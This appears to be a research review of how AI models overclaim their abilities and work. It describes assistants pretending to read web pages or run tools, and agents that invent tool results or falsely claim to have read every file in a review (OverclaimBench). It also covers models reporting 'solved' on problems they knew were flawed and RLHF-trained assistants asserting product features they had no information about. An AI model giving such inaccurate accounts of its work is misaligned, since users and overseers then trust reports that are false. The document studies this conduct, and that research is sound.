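The assistant explicitly refused in 30.7% of all 450 conversations. In the rest, it sometimes answered with a caveat or wrote a program for the user to run, and the search for refusal phrases would have missed less direct refusals, so not all of these conversations involved false claims. O'Brien and colleagues did not count how often the assistant pretended to have done what the user asked.

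Models sometimes claim tools or reading they do not have. Asked to consult a documentation page, one assistant listed "key points from the linked website", but the points described a different method from the one on the page. Another claimed that its code had been "tested against another website". A third, playing a game that required random moves, reported that "the random function returned the number 3". When the user questioned this, it admitted that its numbers were "purely hypothetical".

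Refusals were most common for images, which are hard to fake in a text-only chat, but a summary of an unread web page can look just like a real one. Of the 144 users who expected the assistant to read online sources, 26 (18%) expected this in more than one conversation, but none of the 62 who wanted an image or other media asked for one in more than one conversation. A missing image is an obvious failure, so those users may have learned that the service could not make one, or they may have stopped using it.

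The comparison of refusal rates has another weakness. O'Brien and colleagues left out requests for images, calculations or code execution if the user seemed content with a program instead. That removed many conversations in which the assistant had not refused, so it probably raised the refusal rates for those requests.

Web access and file uploads, like memory, depend on the deployment. The operators of this service could have connected the same OpenAI models to a search tool, but they did not. One user shared two spreadsheets through Google Drive links, and the assistant asked the user to attach them. When the user asked how, it said it could not receive files. Its earlier request would have made sense in a product that accepted uploads.

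The service ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the rates say little about current models.

### Answering without the missing tool

A model can also imply that it used a tool. If a user asks for a bank balance and the model gives a number, the user will assume the number came from the bank.

Cheng and colleagues found many answers of this general type when they removed the tools that tasks required. They called it a false positive when a model correctly completed an "impossible" task. They checked 100 false positives by hand, and in 91 the model had given a final answer without calling any of the required tools.

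They suggest that the models may have memorised the answers, because the tasks came from public benchmarks whose questions and expected answers could have been in the training data. For example, if a benchmark's simulated weather tool always returns 18°C for Oslo on a certain date, a model that has memorised this can answer "18°C" without using a weather tool. A grader that checks only the answer would mark it correct, even though the agent may be unable to look up the weather.

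Cheng and colleagues did not test this explanation. A model might also get some answers right by reasoning, for example by doing a sum that the task would normally leave to a calculator tool. Changing the numbers in the question would help to distinguish memorisation from reasoning, because a memorised answer would then be wrong.

It is also unclear how many of the answers were correct. For all nine models and all four benchmarks, the reported number of false positives equals the number of impossible tasks the model continued with. If all of these were correct completions, DeepSeek-V4-Flash would have solved 106 of the 107 impossible customer-service tasks, though it completed only 17% of the original, possible ones. The count therefore probably includes every task on which a model failed to stop, whether or not its answer was right. The 91 cases still show that models answer without the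 necessary tools, but they are weaker evidence of memorisation than they first appear.

When a request explicitly asks for a tool the system lacks, *The Reasoning Trap* (2025) counts a direct answer as a hallucination even if it never mentions the tool, because the answer should have come from the tool's result. That rule works well for a bank balance but is too strict for simple arithmetic, where a user who asks for a calculator probably just wants the right answer.

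### Reporting results from tools that never ran

Agents also report results from tools they have but did not run. Gurram (2026) tested 13 agents with simulated calendar, weather, medical and shopping tools in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*. The share of runs in which an agent reported a result without running any tool ranged from 0% for GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 7B to 42.5% for Hermes 3 8B. These figures are probably too low, because Gurram's automatic check missed about a third of the cases that a language-model judge flagged.

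The harness caused much of the problem. Commercial models ran no tool in 469 runs. In 462 of those, the model wrote a tool call and a final answer in the same output. The harness accepted the answer and ended the session before the call could run, so any tool result in the answer was the model's prediction.

The rates could be very different in another harness. Qwen2.5 14B called tools in 61% of runs in Gurram's harness but in 93.5% when it used its built-in format for tool calls. Most of the models are also old now.

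The invented results can be convincing. Three people judged 100 of the answers against short descriptions of the tasks, without seeing the values the tools should have returned. The majority accepted at least eight answers from agents that had run no tool.

An agent may fail to use a tool that the model can identify as necessary. Li, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *From Knowing to Acting*, asked 18 models which tools they would need for 310 tasks, then separately let them attempt the tasks. Depending on the model, they named the right tools but did not use them correctly in 4% to 45% of tasks. GPT-5.5 did this in 9%. Li and colleagues scored the tool calls, not what the agents told users, so these are not rates of false claims. But they suggest that knowing which tools exist will not prevent every false report of using one.

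A tool can also run and return nothing useful, and *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) studies the values that models then invent.

### Checking whether an agent read the files

The most detailed evidence on unused functions comes from *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026). In its benchmark, OverclaimBench, agents reviewed collections of files and wrote a short report, and the researchers checked whether the agents had read what they said they had. The tools worked and the tasks were possible, whereas other researchers had broken agents' tools or set them impossible tasks.

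| Scenario | Files | What the agent had to do | Planted problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security audit | 100 | Report the main security risks in a billing service | 4 |
| Infrastructure review | 100 | Assess the security of an infrastructure configuration | 1 |
| Release check | 221 | Decide whether a payments service is ready for release | 4 |
| Proof review | 240 | Check mathematical proofs before sign-off | 3 |
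| Sprint planning | 519 | Choose the next tasks from a software team's backlog | 3 |

Eight commercial models ran in their makers' command-line programs, such as Claude Code and Codex, and four open-weight models ran in Claude Code. Each model attempted every scenario 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three that involved code. This gave 1,140 runs.

To measure what an agent had read, Smyth and colleagues identified every line that appeared in only one file. They counted a file as opened if any of its unique lines appeared in a tool's output, whether the agent had opened the file directly or found the line in a search. Seeing only the file's name did not count.

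Agents were told to explain how they had chosen the scope of their review, so an agent that had skipped files had an obvious place to say so. A judge, Claude Opus 4.8, compared each agent's final message and report with the lists of opened and unopened files. It sorted incomplete reviews by whether the agent falsely claimed the review was complete, did not mention the gap, or admitted it.

### Results by model

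Agents left at least one file unopened in 774 of the 1,140 runs (67.9%). The percentages in the table are shares of these incomplete reviews.

| Model | Incomplete reviews | Claimed to be complete | Did not disclose the gap | Admitted the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75 of 100 | 64.0% | 18.7% | 17.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 of 100 | 59.0% | 0% | 41.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 of 100 | 73.6% | 1.9% | 24.5% |
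| GPT-5.6 Luna | 78 of 100 | 56.4% | 39.7% | 3.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 82 of 100 | 34.1% | 56.1% | 9.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59 of 100 | 57.6% | 37.3% | 5.1% |
| Grok 4.6 | 82 of 100 | 9.8% | 65.9% | 24.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 of 40 | 55.0% | 30.0% | 15.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 60 of 100 | 51.7% | 13.3% | 35.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 60 of 100 | 58.3% | 8.3% | 33.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 67 of 100 | 62.7% | 22.4% | 14.9% |
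| Qwen3.8 27B | 57 of 100 | 73.7% | 8.8% | 17.5% |
| All models | 774 of 1,140 | 52.8% | 27.5% | 19.6% |

The ranking depends on whether the rate is a share of incomplete reviews or of all runs. When Claude Fable 5 left a review incomplete, it claimed complete coverage more often than Claude Sonnet 5 did. But it finished more reviews, so it made the false claim in fewer of its 100 runs (39, against 48 for Claude Sonnet 5).

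Grok 4.6 made few explicit false claims, but it usually let readers assume it had opened everything. GPT-5.6 Terra did the same in one release check, reporting that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules". That was true, but compiling a file does not show its contents to the model, and it had not opened 85 of them.

Some agents said precisely what they had not read. In one proof review, Claude Opus 5 reported that it had read 74 of the 240 proofs line by line and described 113 unread proofs as the main gap in its review.

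A file counts as opened if the agent has seen even one line of it, so a stricter measure would have found more false claims. In 17.8% of the runs where agents opened every file, they saw less than half of the lines. GPT-5.6 Sol claimed to have read all 240 proofs after seeing 57% of their lines, and Smyth and colleagues counted the review as complete.

These rates should not be applied to ordinary code reviews. Smyth and colleagues made the collections large and spread the evidence across many files, partly because simpler collections did not reliably produce false claims. They also developed the scenarios mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have made the results worse for Claude models.

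Smyth and colleagues had the judge assess each incomplete review eight times, and all eight verdicts agreed in 91% of cases. Consistent verdicts can still be wrong, but the explicit claims are often easy to check by hand.

### Forty-one files out of a hundred

In one security audit, Claude Fable 5 opened 41 of the 100 files and saw 42% of the lines. It then told the user, "I read the full service source", which it described as roughly 2,300 lines in about 100 files. Those totals were accurate, but an agent can count files and lines without reading the files.

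The report missed all four planted problems. For example, the billing service stored full card numbers and returned them to users, and it kept password-reset links in a log. Three of the problems were in files that the agent never opened, and the fourth was in a file that it did open.

Input limits cannot explain why the files went unread, because the whole collection came to about 17,000 tokens, or 3.5% of the smallest limit among the commercial models. The agent also had a working tool for reading files, so its false claim was about what it had done rather than what it could do.

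This run was not typical, because Smyth and colleagues chose examples in which the agent's own words made the verdict clear, and then picked those with the lowest coverage. In an even more extreme case, Claude Sonnet 5 claimed to have read 240 proofs in full after opening one.

Across the benchmark, agents that falsely claimed to have read everything missed 58.2% of the planted problems, while agents that opened every file missed 32.4%. The misses depended largely on what the agents had read, not on the false claim itself. Agents reported 83.2% of the problems when they had read all the relevant lines and 1.8% when they had not.

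Agents that admitted a gap missed even more problems (76.8%), partly because many of them were reviewing proofs, where the problems were harder to spot. But their users knew that part of the work remained. A user who believes an agent has read all the code has less reason to check the parts it didn't read.

### Sharing the reading between agents

Some agents can start subagents, which are separate model sessions that each do part of the work and report back. To test whether this helps, Smyth and colleagues ran six Claude and GPT models 1,200 more times on the same scenarios. The agent had to use subagents in half the runs and was not allowed to in the other half. The last row of the table is calculated from their figures.

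| | Subagents forbidden | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of files opened | 86.9% | 97.3% |
| Planted problems reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Incomplete reviews | 342 of 600 | 195 of 600 |
| Incomplete reviews that claimed to be complete | 60.5% | 50.3% |
| Incomplete reviews that claimed to be complete or did not disclose the gap | 80.7% | 93.8% |
| All reviews that claimed to be complete or did not disclose the gap | 46.0% | 30.5% |

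Requiring subagents would give users more thorough reviews and fewer misleading ones. The number of incomplete reviews that misled the user fell from 276 to 183 because far fewer reviews were incomplete. Smyth and colleagues nevertheless conclude that subagents increase coverage but do not improve honesty. The share of incomplete reviews that misled the user did rise.

The rise also doesn't show that using subagents makes an agent less willing to admit a gap. With subagents, many reviews that would have been incomplete became complete. The reviews that were still incomplete may have been different from the start, for example because they had smaller gaps, which are easier to overlook.

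The main agent may not have known about the gap between what was read and what its report claimed. Smyth and colleagues compared the final report with everything the main agent and its subagents had read. If a subagent skipped three files but reported reading them all, the main agent might repeat the claim without seeing any evidence against it. Anthropic has acknowledged that Opus 5 can pass on subagents' claims without checking them. Smyth and colleagues also collected a record of each subagent's session, which they could use to find where the false claims began.

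## How well do models know what they can do?

Some claims are about work that an agent has not done yet. Researchers test whether a model is overconfident about such work by asking it to estimate its chance of success on each of many tasks, then comparing the estimates with its actual success rate.

### Measuring calibration

A well-calibrated model succeeds on about 80% of the tasks it rates at an 80% chance, about 30% of those it rates at 30%, and so on. Two common measures use the stated probability for each task, p, and the outcome, y, which is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure:

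signed gap = mean of p − mean of y

Brier score = mean of (p − y)²

On average, the model is overconfident if the gap is positive and underconfident if it is negative. The Brier score runs from 0, for a model that is certain and always right, to 1, for a model that is certain and always wrong.

The table shows three invented models that each attempted ten tasks and completed five.

| Model | Stated chance of success | Signed gap | Brier score |
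|---|---|---|---|
| C | 80% for every task | +0.30 | 0.34 |
| D | 50% for every task | 0 | 0.25 |
| E | 90% for the five it completed, 70% for the five it failed | +0.30 | 0.25 |

Model D has no gap, but its estimates are no help in choosing tasks for it. Model E is as overconfident as model C, but a user who learned that "70%" means failure could choose its tasks perfectly. D and E get the same Brier score because the score combines two properties:

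Brier score = calibration error − resolution + s(1 − s)

Here, s is the overall success rate. Calibration error measures how far each stated probability is from the success rate on the tasks given that probability. Resolution measures how much those success rates differ from s. Both are 0 for model D and 0.25 for model E.

Researchers also use AUROC, the chance that a model gave a higher estimate to a randomly chosen task it completed than to a randomly chosen task it failed, with ties counting as half. Models C and D score 0.5, the same as guessing, and model E scores 1. AUROC is roughly equivalent to sensitivity (d′) in a test of functions, while the signed gap is closer to response bias.

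### Estimates before and after a task

A model's estimate of its chances before a task helps a user decide whether to assign the task, and its confidence afterwards helps the user decide whether to check the result. A model can be much better at one of these judgements than the other. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) describes a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, that gave itself an 18% chance of completing a task and completed it in 1 of 32 attempts. When it later judged the records of those attempts, it rated 31 of the 32 as successful.

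Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked Llama, GPT and Claude models to estimate how likely they were to solve each of 1,140 Python tasks, then had them attempt the tasks separately. They turned off the reasoning models' hidden thinking so that a model couldn't solve a task before giving its estimate. Every model overestimated how many tasks it would solve, though most predicted better than chance which ones they would solve. More capable Claude models were less overconfident, but Llama and GPT models showed no such trend.

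The researchers gave ten OpenAI and Claude models 499 software problems from SWE-bench Verified and asked them to re-estimate their chance of success after every tool call. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Only GPT-4o, the weakest of the ten, became much less overconfident. The researchers had expected estimates to improve as models worked through longer tasks.

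The Sonnet models quickly gained confidence on tasks they went on to complete, so their estimates became more informative at first. But their confidence also rose slowly on tasks they went on to fail, and in the later steps their estimates separated successes from failures less well than at the start. Several of these models improved again when they reflected on their submitted answers. Reasoning models did no better than the others.

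The newest models in these experiments, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are about a year old. Suvarna and colleagues tested more recent open-weight models on tasks that an agent performs by typing commands into a terminal. Each model gave its estimate after reading only the task description.

| Model | Success rate, easier set | Signed gap | Success rate, harder set | Signed gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
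| GLM-5.2 | 72.8% | +13 points | 62.3% | +15 points |
| Tmax-9B | 55.1% | +22 points | 31.5% | +24 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42.0% | +38 points | 21.6% | +41 points |

All three models lowered their estimates for the harder set, but not by enough. Qwen's success rate fell by about half, while its average estimate fell only from about 80% to about 63%.

On the easier set, GLM-5.2 had a Brier score of 0.21, compared with 0.30 for Tmax and 0.40 for Qwen. If each model had given its average success rate for every task, the scores would have been about 0.20, 0.25 and 0.24. By this measure, none of the models did better than a constant guess, though a model would have to know its average success rate to make that guess. Their estimates could still rank the tasks usefully, as model E's do.

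### Learning from failure

Barkan and colleagues also tested whether experience helps. They offered each model nine Python tasks in a row, paying $1 for a success and charging $1 for a failure. The model could see its earlier decisions and results.

The researchers chose the tasks so that the model had a 50% chance of solving each one. Accepting every offer or declining every offer would therefore earn nothing on average. A model that knew exactly which tasks it could solve would earn an average of 50 cents per offer.

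Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept far fewer offers, about half by the fifth, and its profits rose. Other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more with experience. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its estimates or decisions, and its profit stayed near zero. After nine offers, every model's average estimate was still above 50%.

The models that earned more had become only slightly better at telling which tasks they could solve. Most of the gain came from accepting fewer offers. Declining offers at random would not have raised earnings, but the models' estimates already contained some useful information, which a model wastes if it accepts nearly every offer.

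The models made roughly rational decisions given their estimates, so overconfidence was the main problem. Telling an agent about its past failures may therefore make it more selective, but won't necessarily improve its understanding of what it can do.

### Ability, effort or confidence?

The size of the gap also depends on what the model rates. *Beyond Confidence* (Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 38 kinds of task, including coding, mathematics and translation. After each answer, the model rated its confidence, ability, effort and four other qualities from 1 to 10. The researchers reversed the effort ratings, so that low effort counted as a prediction of success.

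The models' ratings of their own confidence and ability were almost always too optimistic. Their effort ratings were closer to their accuracy on average and in several cases underestimated it. On most types of task, especially those that required reasoning, effort ratings also best predicted which answers were wrong. Confidence and ability ratings were more often the best predictors on tasks that mainly required recalling facts.

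The researchers had to convert the effort ratings into probabilities of success, so the size of each gap depends partly on their conversion method. The finding that effort ratings help identify wrong answers is more reliable because it depends only on the order of the ratings.

In another test, models could decline hard questions after considering one of these qualities. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 28.2% right when it had to answer everything. When it could decline, its accuracy on the questions it answered was 32.2% with no instruction to reflect, 35.2% after considering its confidence, and 39.4% after considering effort.

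Gemini 3 Flash barely improved under any instruction, from 52.4% to 53.2% at best. Its estimates contained information about which questions it would get wrong, but it didn't use them when deciding which questions to decline. This differs from the roughly rational decisions in Barkan and colleagues' experiment, so a tester needs to check a model's decisions as well as its estimates.

None of these tasks covered functions such as sending email, but the results suggest that testers should use the same wording for every assistant they compare, because "Are you able to do this?" and "How much effort would this take?" can give different impressions of the same model.

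### Is the answer about the model itself?

In one of the terminal tasks, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both gave themselves an 88% chance of success. GLM-5.2 completed the task in 26 of 32 attempts, and Qwen3.5-9B never did. Perhaps both models were judging how hard the task looked for an AI agent in general.

*Strangers to Themselves* tested this possibility by asking models to predict their own behaviour. It covered nine evaluations and 12 models, counting three models twice because they ran both with and without reasoning. One evaluation measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer when a user objected, in each school or university subject. The researchers calculated the correlation between the predicted and actual rates, where 1 means they rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means they have no relationship.

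| Information given | Who answered, and about whom | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation | The model, about itself | 0.04 |
| Description of the situation | The model, about AI agents in general | 0.16 |
| The model's record in other situations | The model, about itself | 0.19 |
| The model's record in other situations | A separate model, about the first model | 0.28 |
| The exact test questions | The model, about itself | 0.24 |
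| The exact test questions | The model, about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| The exact test questions | Other models, about themselves (averaged) | 0.35 |

The key control is the question about AI agents in general. If a model used knowledge of its own tendencies, its answers about itself should have predicted its behaviour better than its answers about agents in general. When the model saw the exact test questions, its answers about itself predicted its behaviour no better (the difference between 0.24 and 0.28 is within the margin of error).

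The result for other models is less clear because averaging several answers removes some random errors. In a fairer comparison, each model's answers matched its own behaviour (0.27) only slightly better than they matched the behaviour of other models (0.25).

Asking a model about itself made its answers more flattering. When models had only a description of the situation, they predicted rates of harmful behaviour that were 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. They also predicted higher scores for themselves on a test of knowledge. Frontier models were not clearly better at self-prediction than smaller models, though the study could have missed a small difference.

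### Reading functions off a document

In these results, information about a model improved its predictions, but a separate model made better use of the same record. Similarly, an assistant that reads a design document about the product it runs in may learn from the words "phase 2" that it lacks long-term memory, but any other model could learn this from the same document. The assistant probably has no inner knowledge of its functions that would let it notice if it misread the line or if the document was out of date.

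Models may find it even harder to know their functions than their behaviour. For example, a tendency to give in to objections comes at least partly from training, but engineers can add or remove a memory store after training, so the model would have to learn about the store from its input or by trying to use it.

If the document doesn't mention a function, the model may assume it can do what AI assistants can usually do. It would then overclaim in a product with fewer functions than usual and underclaim in one with more. Claude Code's failure to suggest hooks and plugins to Moore could be underclaiming of this kind, but *Strangers to Themselves* tested behaviour, so this is only a plausible extension of its results.

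A tester could check whether a model's answers about itself draw on more than the document by giving a second model the same document and asking it the same questions about the first model's product. If both models answer equally well, their correct answers show only that they can read the document.

### Training models to assess themselves

Training can improve a model's self-assessment, but it can also change what the model can do. Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, trained six small models to decide whether to solve a maths or science problem themselves or pass it to a stronger model. To find out which problems a model could solve, they sampled five answers to each. In maths, one correct answer was enough, so a model could count as able to solve a problem it usually got wrong.

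The researchers compared supervised training, in which a model learns to reproduce the right decision, with reinforcement learning, in which it receives a reward for deciding correctly. After the simplest supervised method, the models kept on average 34% of their original performance in maths and 20% in science. Reinforcement learning preserved their performance and raised the quality of Qwen3-4B's decisions on maths problems from 0.51 to 0.80, measured as the average of the F1 scores for the two choices.

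Supervised methods designed to protect the model's abilities avoided most of this damage. In a further comparison on maths with Qwen3-4B, they scored 0.62 to 0.75 for decision quality, compared with 0.85 for reinforcement learning.

Some of the improvement carried over to new subjects. Before training, Qwen3-1.7B chose to attempt all 722 programming problems and scored 0.36. Training on maths alone raised its score to 0.64. But Qwen3-4B trained on maths scored only 0.51 on science, compared with 0.64 for the version trained on science.

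Yang and colleagues also present evidence that the trained models had learned something about themselves. On the programming problems, the models' decisions still correlated with their own success (0.22 to 0.32) after the researchers controlled for how well another model, OLMoE, did on each problem. When the researchers instead controlled for the trained models' own success, the correlation between those decisions and OLMoE's success was only 0.04 to 0.09.

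This doesn't contradict *Strangers to Themselves*, whose main results concern models without such training. The evidence is also limited. OLMoE was the only outside comparison and both trained models belonged to the Qwen3 family, so their decisions might reflect what Qwen models generally find difficult. Comparing the two Qwen models problem by problem would be a stronger test.

*Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* used reinforcement learning to train models to predict their own behaviour. Frontier models can get these predictions wrong even in simple cases. Adding a misleading sentence to one maths problem changed GPT-5.5's answer in 9 of 10 trials and Gemini 3.1 Pro's in all 10, but both models predicted that the sentence would not change their answers.

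Training on several types of question improved the overall scores of three smaller models from different families. Training on one type often helped with others, though unevenly. Training on longer conversations made two of the models better at single questions and the third worse at them. After training, a Qwen model could predict a Llama model's behaviour better than the Llama model could predict its own, although another pair of models showed an advantage for self-prediction.

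*Strangers to Themselves* found another difficulty when it trained four models on records of their own behaviour. The models became better at the kind of prediction they had practised, but the training also changed how they behaved, so each model was partly describing an earlier version of itself.

A model trained to answer questions about its functions could have a similar problem, because its answers would go out of date whenever engineers changed the harness. Training a model to consult its current tools and documentation would avoid this, but none of these studies tested it.

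### When models underestimate themselves

Models that are overconfident on average can still underclaim on particular tasks. In a small informal test, a user gave Claude Opus 4.5 twelve multiplication problems, with numbers of 3 to 14 digits, and told it not to use code or a calculator. The model gave itself a 92% chance on the 3-digit problem, 15% on the 6-digit problem and less than 0.5% on problems with 8 or more digits. It solved the first four and gave up on the rest. Its estimates add up to about 2.3 expected successes, so on average they were about 14 percentage points below its actual success rate.

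The user then told the model that another copy of it had solved all twelve problems. The user also told it to make a full effort, solve each problem in two ways and correct any disagreement. This time it solved all twelve, despite giving itself less than a 1% chance on the hardest.

The model's low estimates in the first test reasonably predicted how it would perform with those instructions, since it gave up on the long problems. But they greatly underestimated what it could do with better instructions. Similarly, an assistant that says it can't do a task may be correctly predicting that its next attempt will fail, even if it is able to do the task.

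The evidence is weak, though. It comes from one user, who tested twelve problems, ran each test four times, and discarded one outlying run. The user also tried GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, which were underconfident on the hardest problems too. But they sometimes gave correct answers without showing their work, so they may have run code that the user couldn't see.

A model can also judge one task feasible and a nearly identical one infeasible. In *Mirage of Mastery*, Kale and Nadadur (2025) had four older models write science, technology, engineering and medical problems that the models were confident they could solve. The researchers then changed some terms, translated the instructions and altered the numbers by about 15%. The models called between 46% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) and 79% (GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3) of the altered problems infeasible.

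Kale and Nadadur conclude that the models were overconfident about the original problems because they had memorised similar ones. But the models could instead have underclaimed on the altered versions. The study scored only whether a model considered a problem feasible, not whether it could solve it, so it doesn't show which judgement was wrong. The researchers also checked only a tenth of the altered problems by hand, so some may be inconsistent.

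### Guessing at unknown facts

A model that recognises the limits of its knowledge should decline to answer when it doesn't know a fact. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall, measures how often models guess instead:

hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model declines or gets wrong, not among all questions. A model that answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, answers 12 wrongly and declines 8 has a rate of 12/20, or 60%. A model with 40 correct answers, 12 wrong ones and 48 refusals has a rate of 12/60, or 20%, even though it gave the same number of wrong answers.

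In autumn 2026, Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate of any model, at 4%. GPT-6 Astra's rate at maximum effort was 51% in September, down from 92% for its predecessor, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). The test's questions changed in October, so the September rates may not be directly comparable with Argon's.

A model can know more facts than another and still guess more often when it doesn't know the answer. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%, and a net score of 46. If the net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, as its scale suggests, the model answered about 22% of all questions wrongly, or roughly two-thirds of those it didn't get right. On the same reading, Gemini 4 Carbon, with a net score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%, answered about 59% of questions correctly and only about 5% wrongly.

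Argon's 4% could reflect good knowledge of its limits, a general tendency to decline, or both. The figure also concerns facts about the world rather than the deployed system's functions.

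## Is a false claim about one's own functions dishonest?

An assistant can make a false claim about its functions and still believe it. To call the claim dishonest, a researcher has to show that the assistant didn't believe it, which is much harder than showing that the claim is false.

### What would have to be shown

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines lying as making a statement that differs from one's belief, with the intent that the listener accept it as true. *Telling FIBS* (2026) leaves out the intent and looks for "knowing falsehoods", statements that a model believes to be false given what it has seen in the conversation. People can also be dishonest without lying. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used the word "bullshit" for speech by someone who doesn't care whether it is true, such as a salesman who praises a television's screen without checking what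 kind it is.

When the invented assistant tells a returning user that it remembers her, the claim is a sincere error if the model misread "phase 2", relied on a wrong document or guessed based on what assistants usually do. It is a lie only if the model represented the memory function as missing. If the model would have made the claim regardless of what it believed about the memory function, it was indifferent to the truth.

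A false claim reads the same to the user whether or not it is dishonest, so the wording alone cannot settle the question. Changing the document and asking the model again helps only a little, because if the claim stays the same, the model may be indifferent to whether it is true, or may never have used the document.

### Noticing a flaw and reporting "solved"

The most direct evidence of a gap between what models recognise and what they report comes from mechanics problems rather than questions about functions. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Language Models Can Notice an Impossible Engineering Problem*, gave 14 models 30 pairs of problems. Each pair has a valid problem and a version made impossible by changing one value or assumption. In one pair, a beam rests on a bed that can push it up but not pull it down. The loads lift the beam's left end by 3.49 mm, but the impossible version gives a gauge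 reading of 2.84 mm downward at that end.

A program generated the problems in five families by drawing values from fixed ranges. It kept a problem only if two independent methods agreed on every numerical answer to one part in a million and each common textbook shortcut got at least one answer wrong by more than 10%. For three of the families, separate engineering software confirmed that every planted flaw made the problem impossible.

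The models had to work without tools, and the prompt did not warn them about flaws. Each reply had to end with the status "solved" or "cannot solve". A program graded the replies and counted one as a rejection if it reported "cannot solve" or left out a required answer. The table covers ten of the models, and its second column comes from a separate set of valid problems.

| Model | Valid problems solved (of 25) | Impossible problems rejected (of 30) | Valid problems wrongly rejected (of 30) |
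|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 25 | 30 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 23 | 30 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 24 | 28 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 16 | 28 | 1 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 23 | 27 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 25 | 23 | 0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0 | 10 | 14 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 19 | 7 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 13 | 3 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Models that were better at solving valid problems were not always better at rejecting impossible ones. GPT-5.5 solved fewer valid problems than Claude Opus 4.8 but rejected four times as many impossible ones. GPT-OSS-120B rejected valid problems more often than impossible ones and always cited the difficulty of calculating by hand, so its rejections are not evidence that it detected any flaws.

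Claude Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5 together failed to reject an impossible problem in 12 of 90 replies. All 12 stated the flaw, but in 11 the model answered a corrected version of the problem and reported "solved". In the beam problem, for example, Fable 5.1 wrote that the gauge reading was inconsistent with the rest of the problem, ignored the reading, and gave the answer for a lifted end.

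These 11 replies are hardly lies, because anyone who read one in full would learn about the flaw, though software that read only the status would miss it. In five of the replies, the correction appeared only in the prose, not in the structured answer that such software would process. The labels were also awkward, since neither "solved" nor "cannot solve" describes a problem that the model has repaired and then solved.

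Some of Claude Opus 4.8's replies are harder to excuse. It stated the flaw in 8 of its 23 misses, and in 5 of those it still gave numbers for a state that cannot exist, such as the bending moment left in a beam after a load that would have destroyed it. Other misses look like sincere errors. Claude Sonnet 5 made the relevant check on 14 of the 30 impossible problems but drew the wrong conclusion, and Claude Haiku 4.5 never examined the flaw in 21 of them.

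Two AI models sorted the misses into these types and agreed closely (a kappa of 0.89), but no human expert checked their work. Eight of the 12 misses by the three newer models also involved the gauge, and an engineer might reasonably treat one odd reading as a faulty instrument. But the gap also appears in problems without the gauge. On 20 pairs of simpler problems, the same three models missed 23 flaws and stated 11 of them.

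Yang and Wang then retested four Claude models with the original reply format and with a new one that replaced "cannot solve" with "flawed" and asked for the type of defect and a reason. With the new format, rejections rose from 12 to 30 of the 30 problems for Opus 5, from 9 to 30 for Opus 4.8, and from 27 to 30 for Sonnet 5.5. Sonnet 5 completed 16 problems in both formats, and its rejections of those rose from 0 to 15.

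So the labels may have caused part of the gap. Asking for a defect type may also have prompted the models to look for one, since Opus 4.8 had not stated the flaw in most of its earlier misses. Three of the four models solved fewer valid problems in the new format. Opus 5's score is also unstable. It had rejected 23, 26 and 29 problems in three earlier runs with the original format, and Yang and Wang cannot tell whether the model changed before it scored 12 or its results vary that much.

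Reports about an agent's own work could have the same problem. An agent that has finished half a task but can report only "done" or "failed" will give a false report either way.

### Claims that stop following beliefs

*Machine Bullshit* is more relevant to claims about functions, because its models described product features. A model acted as a shopping assistant with access to the specifications of three products. The user could see only the prices and asked for a particular feature. The researchers varied whether the specifications listed the feature as present in the cheapest product, listed it as absent, or omitted it.

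They tested two small Llama models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give answers that raters prefer. Here the training rewarded the user's immediate satisfaction. The table shows how often each model claimed that the cheapest product had the feature.

| Feature in the specifications | Llama 3 8B, before | Llama 3 8B, after | Llama 2 7B, before | Llama 2 7B, after |
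|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5% | 97.8% | 76.5% | 94.5% |
| Not mentioned | 20.9% | 84.5% | 22.3% | 79.1% |
| Absent | 11.8% | 67.9% | 18.8% | 70.9% |

In one scenario, a customer wanted a television with an OLED screen, but the specifications gave no screen type for two of the three televisions on sale. Before the training, Llama 2's response mentioned that this information was missing. Afterwards, its response suggested that those two televisions could offer "deeper blacks" and more vivid colours, which are selling points of OLED screens.

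If the features listed as present are the real items and those listed as absent are the foils, Llama 3's sensitivity (d′) fell from about 2.3 to 1.5, and its bias (c) fell from about 0 to −1.2. The training made the model much more likely to say yes and somewhat worse at telling true claims from false ones.

To find out whether the model had become confused about the products, the researchers also asked it multiple-choice questions about the features. They took the probability it gave to the first token of its answer as its belief, and calculated a "Bullshit Index" from how closely its claims followed these beliefs:

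index = 1 − |r|

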